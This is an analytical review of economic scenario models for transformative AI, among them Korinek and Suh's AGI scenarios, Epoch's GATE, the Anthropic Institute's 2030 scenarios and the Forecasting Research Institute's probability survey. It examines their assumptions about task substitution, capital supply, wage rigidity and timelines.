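All four scenarios use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Korinek and Suh also show an example with 0.2, but they raise the capital stock tenfold in it, so it does not isolate the effect of the elasticity. If only the elasticity changes and capital stays at its starting level, the wage in their equations peaks when machines can do 49 percent of tasks at an elasticity of 0.8, 58 percent at 0.5 and 70 percent at 0.2. In all three cases, the wage falls to the same floor when machines can do 82 percent of tasks. Wages therefore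 rise for longer and then fall more suddenly when tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

The elasticity has a larger effect on growth. In the business-as-usual scenario, the same 1 percent of automation a year would raise wages by 1.25 percent a year with an elasticity of 0.2, and by 5 percent with 0.8.

Economists have no direct measure of the elasticity of substitution between tasks as small as Korinek and Suh's, so they rely on related evidence. For *GATE* (2025), its model of AI and economic growth, the research group Epoch AI started from a review of earlier studies that put the elasticity for the whole economy between 0.45 and 0.87, and chose a default of about 0.6. Users can choose values from about 0.17 to 0.83. If machines did an unlimited amount of one third of all tasks and nothing else changed, the combined output of all tasks would rise by 8 percent at the bottom of this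 range, by 87 percent at the default, and to more than seven times its old level at the top. Epoch limits the range partly because extreme values can make the calculations unstable. The model's design also rules out values above 1.

The economy-wide elasticity between capital and labour is more likely to be too high than too low as a guide to the elasticity across tasks, for a reason Jones and Tonetti explain. When wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms use more machines for the tasks machines already do, and they also switch more tasks from workers to machines. The economy-wide figure includes both responses, while the elasticity across tasks excludes the second.

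Jones and Tonetti describe the elasticity across tasks as substantially less than one. This fits the historical record, in which machines have improved enormously, yet standard growth accounting finds that capital as a whole has become less productive. One would expect this if tasks are poor substitutes, because as capital spreads to more tasks, each task gets a smaller share of it, which lowers capital's productivity by more than better machines raise it. They also calculate that 87 percent of productivity growth in US private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. But this result already assumes an elasticity below 1, and it relies on lists of automated tasks that they obtained from ChatGPT, a step they call heroic. The evidence favours an elasticity below 1 but does not establish how far below.

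Critics of Jones and Tonetti disagree about whether this number is the real issue. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the gap between the two camps largely to economists' belief in weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds much of Jones's argument sensible but expects automation much earlier. It expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. Korinek and Suh's results support the emphasis on timing. They also use weak links but still get 18 percent growth, because in their AGI scenarios the last weak link disappears on a date they chose in advance.

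### Dates that follow from investment

In GATE, the date human-level AI arrives depends on how much the economy invests in AI. A hypothetical planner divides each year's output between consumption, chips, research into better chips and software, and ordinary capital. Chips and research together determine "effective compute", the amount of computing adjusted for software efficiency. More effective compute allows larger training runs, which let machines do more tasks. That raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. Chip factories take about two years to build, so costs rise steeply when investment outpaces construction.

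The most important input is how much computing it would take to train AI that can do everything. Epoch uses 10^36.5 operations, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41, figures taken from a 2020 report that compared AI with the human brain and evolution. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 operations. In GATE, letting a model compute for longer on each task can make up for a training run about 300 times too small.

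If effective training compute grew tenfold every year, a little faster than the combined computing and software trends Epoch quotes, full automation would become possible around 2033 with the default requirement, late 2029 with the lowest and late 2037 with the highest. This is a rough calculation, not Epoch's. Uncertainty about the requirement alone moves the date by eight years, even before accounting for how investment might respond.

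GATE users can also load preset inputs, such as the 5th or 95th percentile of each one. These presets make poor bounds because, if the inputs are independent, the chance that all of them are at or above their 95th percentile is far less than one in twenty.

GATE and Korinek and Suh's model each explain something the other leaves out. GATE has no wages, prices or interest rates, because the planner allocates everything directly. Korinek and Suh leave open whether full automation is achievable, but it is in every GATE run, so GATE has no equivalent of their business-as-usual scenario. An optional feature makes investors unsure whether AI will be able to do every task, and they invest more cautiously as a result, but full automation still turns out to be achievable. Epoch notes that GATE's automation dates might be too early or too late, because the model leaves out shortages of training data,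 which could delay automation, and reduces all software progress to a single number, which could hide breakthroughs as well as obstacles.

### How the dates have aged

Counting from Hinton's estimate in May 2023, the aggressive scenario reaches full automation in 2028 and the baseline in 2043. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, now expects something close to the aggressive date. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They all also expect that in 2027 AI companies will probably have AI that outperforms the best human researchers, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

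Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI may account for around 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, they calculate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave this less than a 4 percent chance by November. They then project recent trends forward in several ways, and most of the results fall between early 2027 and the middle of 2028.

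At least some serious forecasters now put Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario near the middle of the range they consider possible, rather than at its edge. An analyst who takes "5 to 20 years" from the paper and starts counting in late 2026 would get 2031 to 2046 and miss the futures that these forecasters think most likely. Scenario sets with dates should give calendar years and the year those dates were chosen.

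Lifland and colleagues' forecast only partly matches the aggressive scenario. They forecast AI that can automate all white-collar work, which leaves out much physical work. They also forecast when such AI will exist, whereas machines in Korinek and Suh's model take over a task as soon as they can do it cost-effectively. Real firms take much longer to automate. The closest of the four scenarios is probably the bout of automation, in which AI takes over office work rapidly and other tasks more slowly.

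### The case for slower timelines

The AI Futures Project's record is a reason for caution, because its forecasts changed a lot within a year and could change again, in either direction. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared events with the group's scenario *AI 2027* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July they had raised their estimate to about 75 percent. At 65 percent, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would have come between late 2027 and the middle of 2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. The August edition brought the dates only slightly closer,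 and the November edition moved them a great deal.

The November evidence also concerns only one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Several of the projections rely on the same few months of data. One uses AI companies' own reports of how much AI helps their staff, which Lifland and colleagues say may be too optimistic. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

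Computing power gives another reason for doubt. At the tenfold growth assumed above, the largest training run by the end of 2027 would use about one-sixtieth of the computing power in GATE's lowest requirement for full automation, even with the allowance for longer computing on each task. Either that requirement is too high or the forecast is too early. The requirement has weaker support because it rests on a 2020 comparison with biology, whereas METR based its estimate on observations of what AI companies are doing now. GATE's requirement also covers physical tasks, which the forecast does not.

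Other forecasters expect later dates. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before the November evidence, puts the chance of what it calls powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6 percent. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and notes that many people remain sceptical of the shorter dates.

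Recent forecasting results, however, count against the sceptics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions over 18 months and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what they promised in six months tended to arrive within six to eighteen months.

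Even if AI that can do nearly all office work arrives in 2030 instead of 2027, it will still come thirteen years before 2043, the baseline AGI scenario's date. The slower case is a good reason to keep a scenario in which the November forecasters are wrong by several years, but not to treat 2043 as the central date. Korinek's later model with Jones and colleagues partly avoids this problem by ending in 2030.

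## The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic Institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* in September 2026. Its authors include Anton Korinek, who co-wrote the AGI scenarios of 2024, and Charles Jones, whose work on weak links points to slow growth. The paper combines both outlooks in one model of the US economy, with settings called modest, substantial and extreme change. The results describe January 2030, only three and a half years after the model starts in mid-2026.

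The model divides jobs into two groups. Cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work) employ 62.4 percent of workers, and AI affects only the tasks in this group. The second group is all other occupations, such as building, driving and cooking. As AI takes over cognitive work, firms need fewer cognitive workers. Demand for workers in the second group rises because the economy has grown and their work is now scarce. Some people therefore have to change occupation, and unemployment depends on how fast they do so.

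### The inputs and where they come from

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected task share | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Diffusion | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gain per task (logarithm) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Automation share | same as 2030 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| New tasks per automated task | same as 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
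| Effectiveness of a job search outside one's own group | 0.17 in normal times | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Share of missing workers that growing occupations advertise for each month | not given | 10% | 25% | 50% |

Korinek and colleagues measured little beyond the starting point. The 0.14 is the share of working time spent on tasks for which people already use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, at work. The researchers counted a task at half weight if Claude only assists. They based the diffusion figure on a government survey of firms and adjusted it downwards by judgement. They took the normal pace of job-switching from a US household survey, in which about one in seven unemployed people who find work change group. That gives the 0.17, meaning an office worker's search outside office work is 17 percent as effective as her search within it.

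Other numbers in the scenarios come from earlier research. The 0.5 new tasks per automated task in the modest scenario matches Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate for 1987 to 2017. In the four decades before that, new tasks had roughly kept pace with automated ones. The automation shares draw on records of how people use Claude. About half of conversations in the chat product look like automation, as does about three quarters of use through other companies' software. The automation share of 0.5 therefore reflects chat use today, while 0.9 is a guess about a world in which AI mostly works as an agent.

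Korinek and colleagues label the 2030 values of the first three inputs as scenario assumptions. The gain per task has some empirical support, since it starts near the gains found in field trials and at leading firms. The assumed gains are well below Anthropic's own estimate from Claude conversations, a log gain of 1.6, which means work done about five times as fast. Even the extreme scenario reaches only half that log gain by 2030.

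From the modest scenario to the extreme one, most of the inputs shift as expected, towards more powerful AI and more trouble for workers. The exception is in the last row of the table. Employers in growing occupations recruit five times as fast in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, so unemployment in the extreme scenario, though the highest of the three, is lower than it would otherwise be.

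### The results

| January 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with the no-AI path | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP, compared with the no-AI path | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, compared with the no-AI path | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
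| Wage in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The modest scenario adds about ten months of ordinary growth. In the substantial scenario, the economy ends up growing faster than it did at the peak of the dot-com boom (4.7 percent in 1999), and the labour share falls nearly as far in four years as it did in the four decades after 1980. The extreme scenario has no parallel in American history. For comparison, annual unemployment peaked at just under 10 percent after the 2008 financial crisis.

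Workers as a group gain little from the 9.7 percent rise in the average wage in the extreme scenario. Total pay is only 0.5 percent above the no-AI path, and the average rises because about 8 percent fewer people have jobs. Nearly all of the gain in GDP goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81 percent higher. In principle, that gain is large enough to compensate the cognitive workers who lose.

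The extreme scenario's 15 percent growth rate would be temporary. Anthropic's website for the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, describes an economy that doubles in size every four and a half years, but this extends the growth of a single year. AI adoption in the model follows S-curves, and 2029 falls on the steep part in the extreme scenario. If the same curves continued past 2030, where Korinek and colleagues stop, AI would be doing 57 percent of all tasks by January 2033, close to the 62.4 percent that are cognitive. Growth would have to slow soon afterwards.

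Anthropic's summary also overstates how much work AI does in the extreme scenario. It describes AI that beats people at the vast majority of knowledge work and does nearly all of those tasks by itself. In the paper, AI could do about 80 percent of cognitive work by 2030 but does just under half.

### How moderate inputs produce a twentyfold range

None of the first three inputs varies by more than a factor of three. The affected task share is 2.5 times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, diffusion is 3 times as high, and the gain per task is 2.7 times as high. The basic formula multiplies them:

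- Modest: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.012
- Substantial: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.054
- Extreme: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.24

The last product is twenty times the first. Multiplying each product by the labour share of 0.6 gives TFP gains of 0.7, 3.2 and 14.4 percent, compared with 0.7, 3.1 and 13.4 percent in the full model. The full model's 3.1 percent includes a small contribution from faster research, which the exact figure of 2.9 percent in the basic-formula comparison leaves out. Since simple multiplication reproduces almost all of the paper's TFP results, objections to them are better directed at the three inputs than at the model.

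In the substantial scenario, the model gives a GDP gain of 8.3 percent, while the usual rule of thumb, multiplying the TFP gain by 1.5, would give 4.7 percent. TFP contributes roughly 3 points of the model's figure and extra capital about 5.5, while higher unemployment subtracts about half a point. Every task that moves from a worker to a machine requires more machines, and the worker can then produce something else. The automation share therefore has a large effect on GDP, although it has no effect on TFP in the basic formula.

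The paper's equations can be used to vary only the automation share and the creation of new tasks, while AI stays as capable, widely used and productive as in the substantial scenario. With the modest scenario's values for those two factors, GDP ends up about 6 percent above the no-AI path and the average wage about 3 percent above it. With the extreme scenario's values, GDP is about 12 percent above the no-AI path and the average wage hardly changes. The TFP gain is about 3 percent in both cases. These calculations assume that displaced workers find new jobs at once, so the GDP figures are somewhat too high.

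None of the three scenarios shows this trade-off, because more capable AI always comes with more automation in them. Korinek and colleagues do give one mixed case in a footnote, which combines the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's disruption and a scarce supply of capital. GDP rises by 7.2 percent, but workers as a group lose income equal to 4.3 percent of GDP. They fare worse than in any of the three headline scenarios, and GDP grows less than in two of them.

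### Capital supply and the sign of the wage effect

How much capital becomes available when its return rises is the same in all three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the price of renting capital. They rerun the model with other values:

| Capital supply elasticity | Substantial: GDP | Substantial: average wage | Extreme: GDP | Extreme: average wage |
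|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6.4% | −1.6% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3 (used in the scenarios) | +8.3% | +2.1% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6 | +9.1% | +3.7% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +5.6% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

With a value of 1 instead of 3, AI lowers the average wage. Computers and data centres are scarcer, so their rental price rises more, and each 1 percent increase lowers wages by about two thirds of a percent.

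The case for an elasticity of 3 is thin. It is half of a long-run estimate of 6 by Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, who thought even 6 was conservative because much of the evidence points to a less responsive supply. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that 3 is higher than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They prefer a fairly high number because AI needs mostly computing equipment, which companies finance on world markets and can build in a year or two. That is reasonable, but shortages of chips, electricity or building permits would lower the number. They call the elasticity "neither measured nor a dimension of the scenarios", and readers who see only the main results would conclude that AI raises average pay whatever happens.

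### Lower pay or lost jobs

All three scenarios also share the assumption that cognitive wages close half the gap to their new level in a year. Until wages have fallen far enough, firms lay off the workers they can't afford at the going wage. In the extreme scenario, the speed of adjustment has these effects:

| Share of the wage gap closed in a year | Cognitive wage | Cognitive employment | Cognitive unemployment | GDP |
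|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, at once | −42.2% | −1.3% | 2.6% | +36.6% |
| Half (used in the scenarios) | −11.5% | −21.5% | 17.9% | +32.4% |
| A quarter | −2.9% | −25.9% | 21.7% | +30.5% |
| A tenth | +2.8% | −28.5% | 24.0% | +29.2% |

The assumed rigidity of wages affects GDP fairly little, but it determines whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs. With fully flexible wages, almost all of them keep their jobs but earn 42 percent less than they would have without AI. With very rigid wages, those who stay employed earn slightly more, but one in four is out of work. The three scenarios therefore don't show whether to prepare for mass unemployment or a collapse in professional pay, because that depends on how rigid wages are, which nobody has estimated precisely.

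Employers rarely cut the pay of people who keep their jobs, which suggests that wages close about a tenth of the gap each year. But new hires' wages follow productivity closely, and displaced workers typically earn 10 to 20 percent less in their next job, which suggests faster adjustment. Korinek and colleagues chose a rate in between because wages tend to fall when a shock is large and visible, as when pay cuts became common in 2009 and 2020.

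The model fixes the elasticity across tasks at 0.5. With any value below 1, cognitive employment can only fall if AI creates no more than one new task for each one it automates. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the economists who reviewed a draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. For those jobs to grow in the model, demand for the cheaper work would have to rise enough to outweigh the labour saved. Korinek and colleagues do not publish a run with a higher elasticity.

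### Why early data cannot tell the scenarios apart

All three scenarios start from the same affected task share and diffusion in mid-2026, and each then follows its own S-curve. Applying the paper's formulas for those curves gives the share of all tasks in the economy that AI does or helps with:

| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| January 2027 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
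| January 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| January 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17.0% |
| January 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

At the start of 2028, the modest and substantial scenarios differ by about half a percent in the level of TFP, a gap that ordinary swings in productivity would hide. Only the extreme scenario would stand out by then, with a TFP gain of nearly 3 percent. Korinek and colleagues say that almost all of the divergence in their results comes after 2027.

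The calm labour market of 2026 rules out none of the three scenarios. In July, Peter McCrory, one of the paper's authors, saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market, according to Fortune (2026), and no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, but the model starts at 3.8 percent, and its modest scenario ends at only 3.9. Readers should therefore look at how much unemployment rises in each scenario (0.1, 0.8 and 8.1 points) and ignore the levels. The same applies to the labour share. The model starts it at a conventional 60 percent, but Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that it had fallen to a record low of 53 percent by the second quarter of 2026.

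Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast AI's capabilities, its spread and its productivity gains are growing. This is more plausible for the inputs than for GDP or jobs, since the table implies that AI's share of tasks roughly quintuples by January 2028 in the extreme scenario but less than doubles in the modest one. Other economic shocks could still make the early signs harder to interpret.

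But the inputs will be useful signals only if researchers measure them as they are defined in the model, and so far they don't. The survey by Bick, Blandin and colleagues implies that American workers already use AI in at least 8 percent of cases, which is nearly six times the paper's starting value and twice what the modest scenario reaches in 2030. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because the survey counts a worker who uses AI for a small piece of a task, whereas Korinek and colleagues give assistive use half weight and leave out tasks with little AI use. Even so, the starting value looks low. Some of the reviewers told Anthropic that the modest scenario understates what is already visible in the data, and this comparison supports their view.

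Data on firms, by contrast, suggest that adoption is slowing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, cites figures from the payments company Ramp showing that the share of businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August, to 56.1 percent. But existing customers may still be rapidly deepening their use, and the model's diffusion input depends on both the number of customers and how deeply they use AI.

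### The grounds for the bounds

Korinek and colleagues justify their shares of affected tasks with the task ratings that Eloundou and colleagues first published in 2023. The shares of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 correspond to the low end, the middle and nearly the high end of those ratings. Acemoglu's share of one fifth and the OECD's share of one half come from the same source. The most capable AI in the set can therefore do about what raters in 2023 thought language models could do with plenty of extra software. Many forecasters now expect AI to do much more than that by 2030.

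The low bound on capability has little effect on the scenario set, because the model already caps the affected task share at 0.624. If AI could do every cognitive task by 2030, the extreme scenario's TFP gain would be about a quarter larger. The choices of 0.6 for diffusion and 0.80 for the gain per task deserve more justification than they get.

The path also starts and ends on different measures. The 0.14 for 2026 reflects what people do with Claude, while the values for 2030 reflect what raters thought possible, so some of the apparent growth in AI's reach comes from the change in measure.

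The second justification is the range of published predictions. Korinek and colleagues place the modest scenario close to Acemoglu and the OECD, the substantial one with Goldman Sachs and similar forecasts from 2023, and the extreme one with research on AGI. The scenarios match these predictions in size, but not always in speed. Acemoglu estimates a GDP gain of about 1 percent over ten years, while the modest scenario reaches 1.6 percent by January 2030. In its final year, the modest scenario adds 0.4 points to annual growth, about four times what his estimate implies. The substantial scenario adds 3.4 points in its final year, compared with 1.5 in Goldman Sachs's forecast.

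Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The Institute's scenarios range from 0.4 to about 13, leaving out both ends. Omitting the top is easier to defend. With added brakes such as cautious investors and slow job-switching, the GATE model in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives growth of 12 percent when machines do 40 percent of tasks. The Institute's extreme scenario has slightly faster growth with AI doing 30 percent of tasks, so it is already near the upper end of what a deliberately restrained version of an aggressive model produces.

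Jones himself has published lower numbers. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* notes that his 2026 paper with Tonetti puts output 4 percent higher by 2040. That is half the substantial scenario's gain, ten years later. Conversable Economist also reads his recent journal article as a case for modest growth effects in the medium term. The set includes a scenario consistent with his view, but its middle scenario is not every author's best guess.

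### What 10,980 Americans expect

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 to see how their scenarios compare with public opinion. They asked which of eight tasks AI would be able to do as well as a professional, from writing routine emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also asked how widely people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. They then converted each person's answers into inputs and ran the model on them.

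| Input | Median American | Nearest scenario value |
|---|---|---|
| Affected task share | 0.44 | 0.5 (extreme) |
| Diffusion | 0.40 | 0.4 (substantial) |
| Gain per task | 0.44 | 0.45 (substantial) |
| Automation share | 0.47 | 0.50 (modest) |
| Effectiveness of a job search outside one's own group | 0.064 | 0.08 (substantial) |

At the median, GDP is 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment is 4.6 percent, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. (Anthropic's website gives 10 percent for GDP and around 5 percent for unemployment.) A quarter of respondents gave answers that imply a GDP gain of less than 3 percent, and another quarter gave answers that imply more than 19 percent.

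The survey is a weak check on the scenarios. Respondents did not forecast GDP or unemployment; the model calculates both from their answers. For inputs the survey did not cover, including capital supply, wage adjustment and the creation of new tasks, Korinek and colleagues used the substantial scenario's values, which pulls the results towards that scenario. The final figures include only the 3,259 people who answered every question for 2030. Respondents also disagreed widely, with about 30 percent expecting AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, so the median does not represent a consensus.

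The affected task share depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. When Korinek and colleagues asked cognitive workers how much of their working time would go to tasks that AI could do by 2030, the median answer was 27 percent. The list of eight tasks implies 71 percent. Using 27 percent would give an affected task share of about 0.17, below the modest scenario's, and would cut the TFP gain implied by the median answers from about 4.6 percent to 1.8 percent. People may underestimate AI's effect on their own jobs, or a list of eight striking tasks may poorly represent office work. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

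The median American expects AI to have nearly the capability of the extreme scenario and the automation of the modest one. None of the three scenarios combines the two. This expectation does not make the combination likely, but it weakens the assumption that AI will work alone more as it becomes more capable.

### Omissions and economists' responses

Korinek and colleagues list the factors their model leaves out, which would change its results in different directions. Advances in robotics would raise growth but undermine the paper's most optimistic figure, the 33.6 percent wage gain for manual and service workers. Those workers gain because AI can't do their work and few office workers move into it quickly. Including the drop in spending that follows layoffs would raise unemployment. Business cycles and financial crises could completely outweigh the effects of AI in the modest scenario. Gizmodo's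 *Anthropic builds model to predict economy in 2030* points out that the model also leaves out an AI investment bubble and its collapse.

The model also understates displaced workers' losses. An analyst who becomes an electrician immediately earns a full electrician's wage, with no penalty for lost seniority or skills. The results therefore leave out the earnings losses of 10 to 20 percent that Korinek and colleagues cite when they discuss wage adjustment.

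The model's other large gap is in research. AI raises the research budget only by making the economy bigger, and new ideas never feed back into better AI. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas ends up just 0.6 percent above its no-AI path. Korinek and colleagues call the effect a probable lower bound. Yet Anthropic expects the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The scenario assumes the results of self-improvement, in the form of a high gain per task, but leaves out what such AI would do for the rest of science. More than one reviewer argued that the model may underestimate AI's effect on research.

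The reviewers also disagreed about the top of the range, and some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. One of the reviewers, the economist Ben Moll, has since written an essay with Alex Imas that dismisses predictions of double-digit growth in the next decade. Nolan reports the essay alongside the paper, though it is a general argument and not a reply. Moll and Imas note that becoming ten times richer in 15 years takes growth of 16.6 percent a year. The extreme scenario has the same growth rate for 2029, which Korinek and colleagues give as 15.4 because they report growth in logarithms.

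Moll thinks such growth would require five things. Automation would have to spread faster than ever before, and people would have to keep buying what AI makes cheap. Demand would have to keep up with all the extra output, AI would have to start improving itself, and no major cyber incident could wreck trust and investment. The model deals with only one of these, the limited appetite for cheap goods, through its low elasticity across tasks. It takes fast diffusion as an input, builds the effect of self-improvement into another input, and leaves out the possibility of weak demand or cyber incidents. The paper therefore shows what would follow if Moll's conditions held, but it contains little evidence that they will. His objection weakens the extreme scenario as a forecast, though Korinek and colleagues never called it one. The scenario is still useful for studying what such an economy would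 do to wages and jobs.

Users of the public version of the model can also choose inputs that lead to worse outcomes than the "extreme" scenario, which is one chosen set of inputs. According to Gizmodo, the model can produce an economy 50 percent larger than today's with nearly 30 percent unemployment.

### The sponsor's interest

Anthropic sells the technology whose effects the paper estimates. Korinek and McCrory work there, and Claude helped with the research and writing. Much of the data behind the inputs comes from Claude's users, who may not be typical of people who use AI at work.

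Anthropic has reasons to favour large estimates of AI's economic effects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year, according to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double digit growth*, and growth in the extreme scenario is at the top of that range. Even a scenario with 12 percent unemployment, which reflects badly on AI, presents the product as enormously powerful. However, Korinek and colleagues used a much smaller gain per task than Anthropic's own estimate, and they published their equations and a tool that lets critics change the inputs. Outside reviewers included Acemoglu, who expects very little from AI, though Anthropic did not ask any of them to endorse the conclusions.

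The company's interest shows more clearly in how it uses the results. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026), published three months before the paper, argued that the central challenge would be sharing the gains, not producing growth. On its website, the company now draws the same conclusion from the extreme scenario. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads the institute, went further in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact…* (2026). He said that growth on that scale would give governments options "unimaginable today", and that "Policymakers should get ready to spend." Yet he also told NPR that he expects AI to enter the economy more slowly than people think, and the extreme scenario rules out slow adoption.

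## The Forecasting Research Institute's scenarios with probabilities

The Anthropic Institute treats adoption as an input, so its extreme scenario cannot show what happens if AI becomes very capable but firms are slow to use it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, built a scenario set that leaves adoption open. Its three scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030 and include no economic numbers. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups for the probability of each scenario and for forecasts of growth, work and wealth if it came true.

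### Three descriptions of 2030

In the slow scenario, AI is "a capable assisting technology for humans". In the moderate one it is "an effective collaborator across creative, corporate, and technical arenas", and in the rapid one it is capable of "competing with the best human minds and workers". The full descriptions run to several paragraphs each and give concrete examples:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
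|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, few new ideas | Labs that run largely on AI improve solar cells and fusion parts | Years of research take months or days |
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person a day | Almost all that take up to five days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would release after normal editing | Novels of prize-winning quality |
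| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

A capability counts only if AI can do the work as reliably as a professional and for no more than the professional's pay. Respondents had to judge for themselves whether anyone would use it. Even the slow scenario assumes better AI than existed in 2025, so the set has no scenario in which progress stops.

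### Who answered

Four groups took part between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts the researchers contacted completed it. Only two of the 69 economists came from the researchers' list of well-known economists, and 63 percent had never published in any of the field's top five journals, although the Forecasting Research Institute calls them "leading" in its public summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

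On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent and the public gave it 18. AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62 percent, almost the same as the economists' 61. Individuals differed far more than the group averages did. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario less than 17 percent, and another quarter gave it more than 60.

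### What the economists expect

The table gives the economists' median forecasts. "Expected" forecasts allow for every way AI might develop, and "rapid" ones assume the rapid scenario. Growth rates are averages over the five years before the date shown.

| | Latest figure | Expected, 2030 | Rapid, 2030 | Expected, 2050 | Rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
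| TFP growth a year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation (share of adults working or looking for work) | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Share of work hours in which AI helps | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

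Most economists expect much better AI and almost unchanged growth. Their most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of chips and energy. Their growth forecast of 2.5 percent is still higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected, which were about 2 percent for the late 2020s.

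According to the paper's abstract, "experts" expect growth of around 4 percent under rapid progress. The expert groups' median forecasts for 2050 are 3.5 percent for economists, 4.0 for superforecasters and 5.3 for AI experts. The public's median is 4.5.

These probabilities allow a useful check on the forecasts, whatever the general case against attaching them to scenarios. The economists forecast growth to 2030 of 2.0 percent in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate and 3.3 percent in the rapid. Weighting these by the probabilities gives 2.5 percent, equal to their overall forecast.

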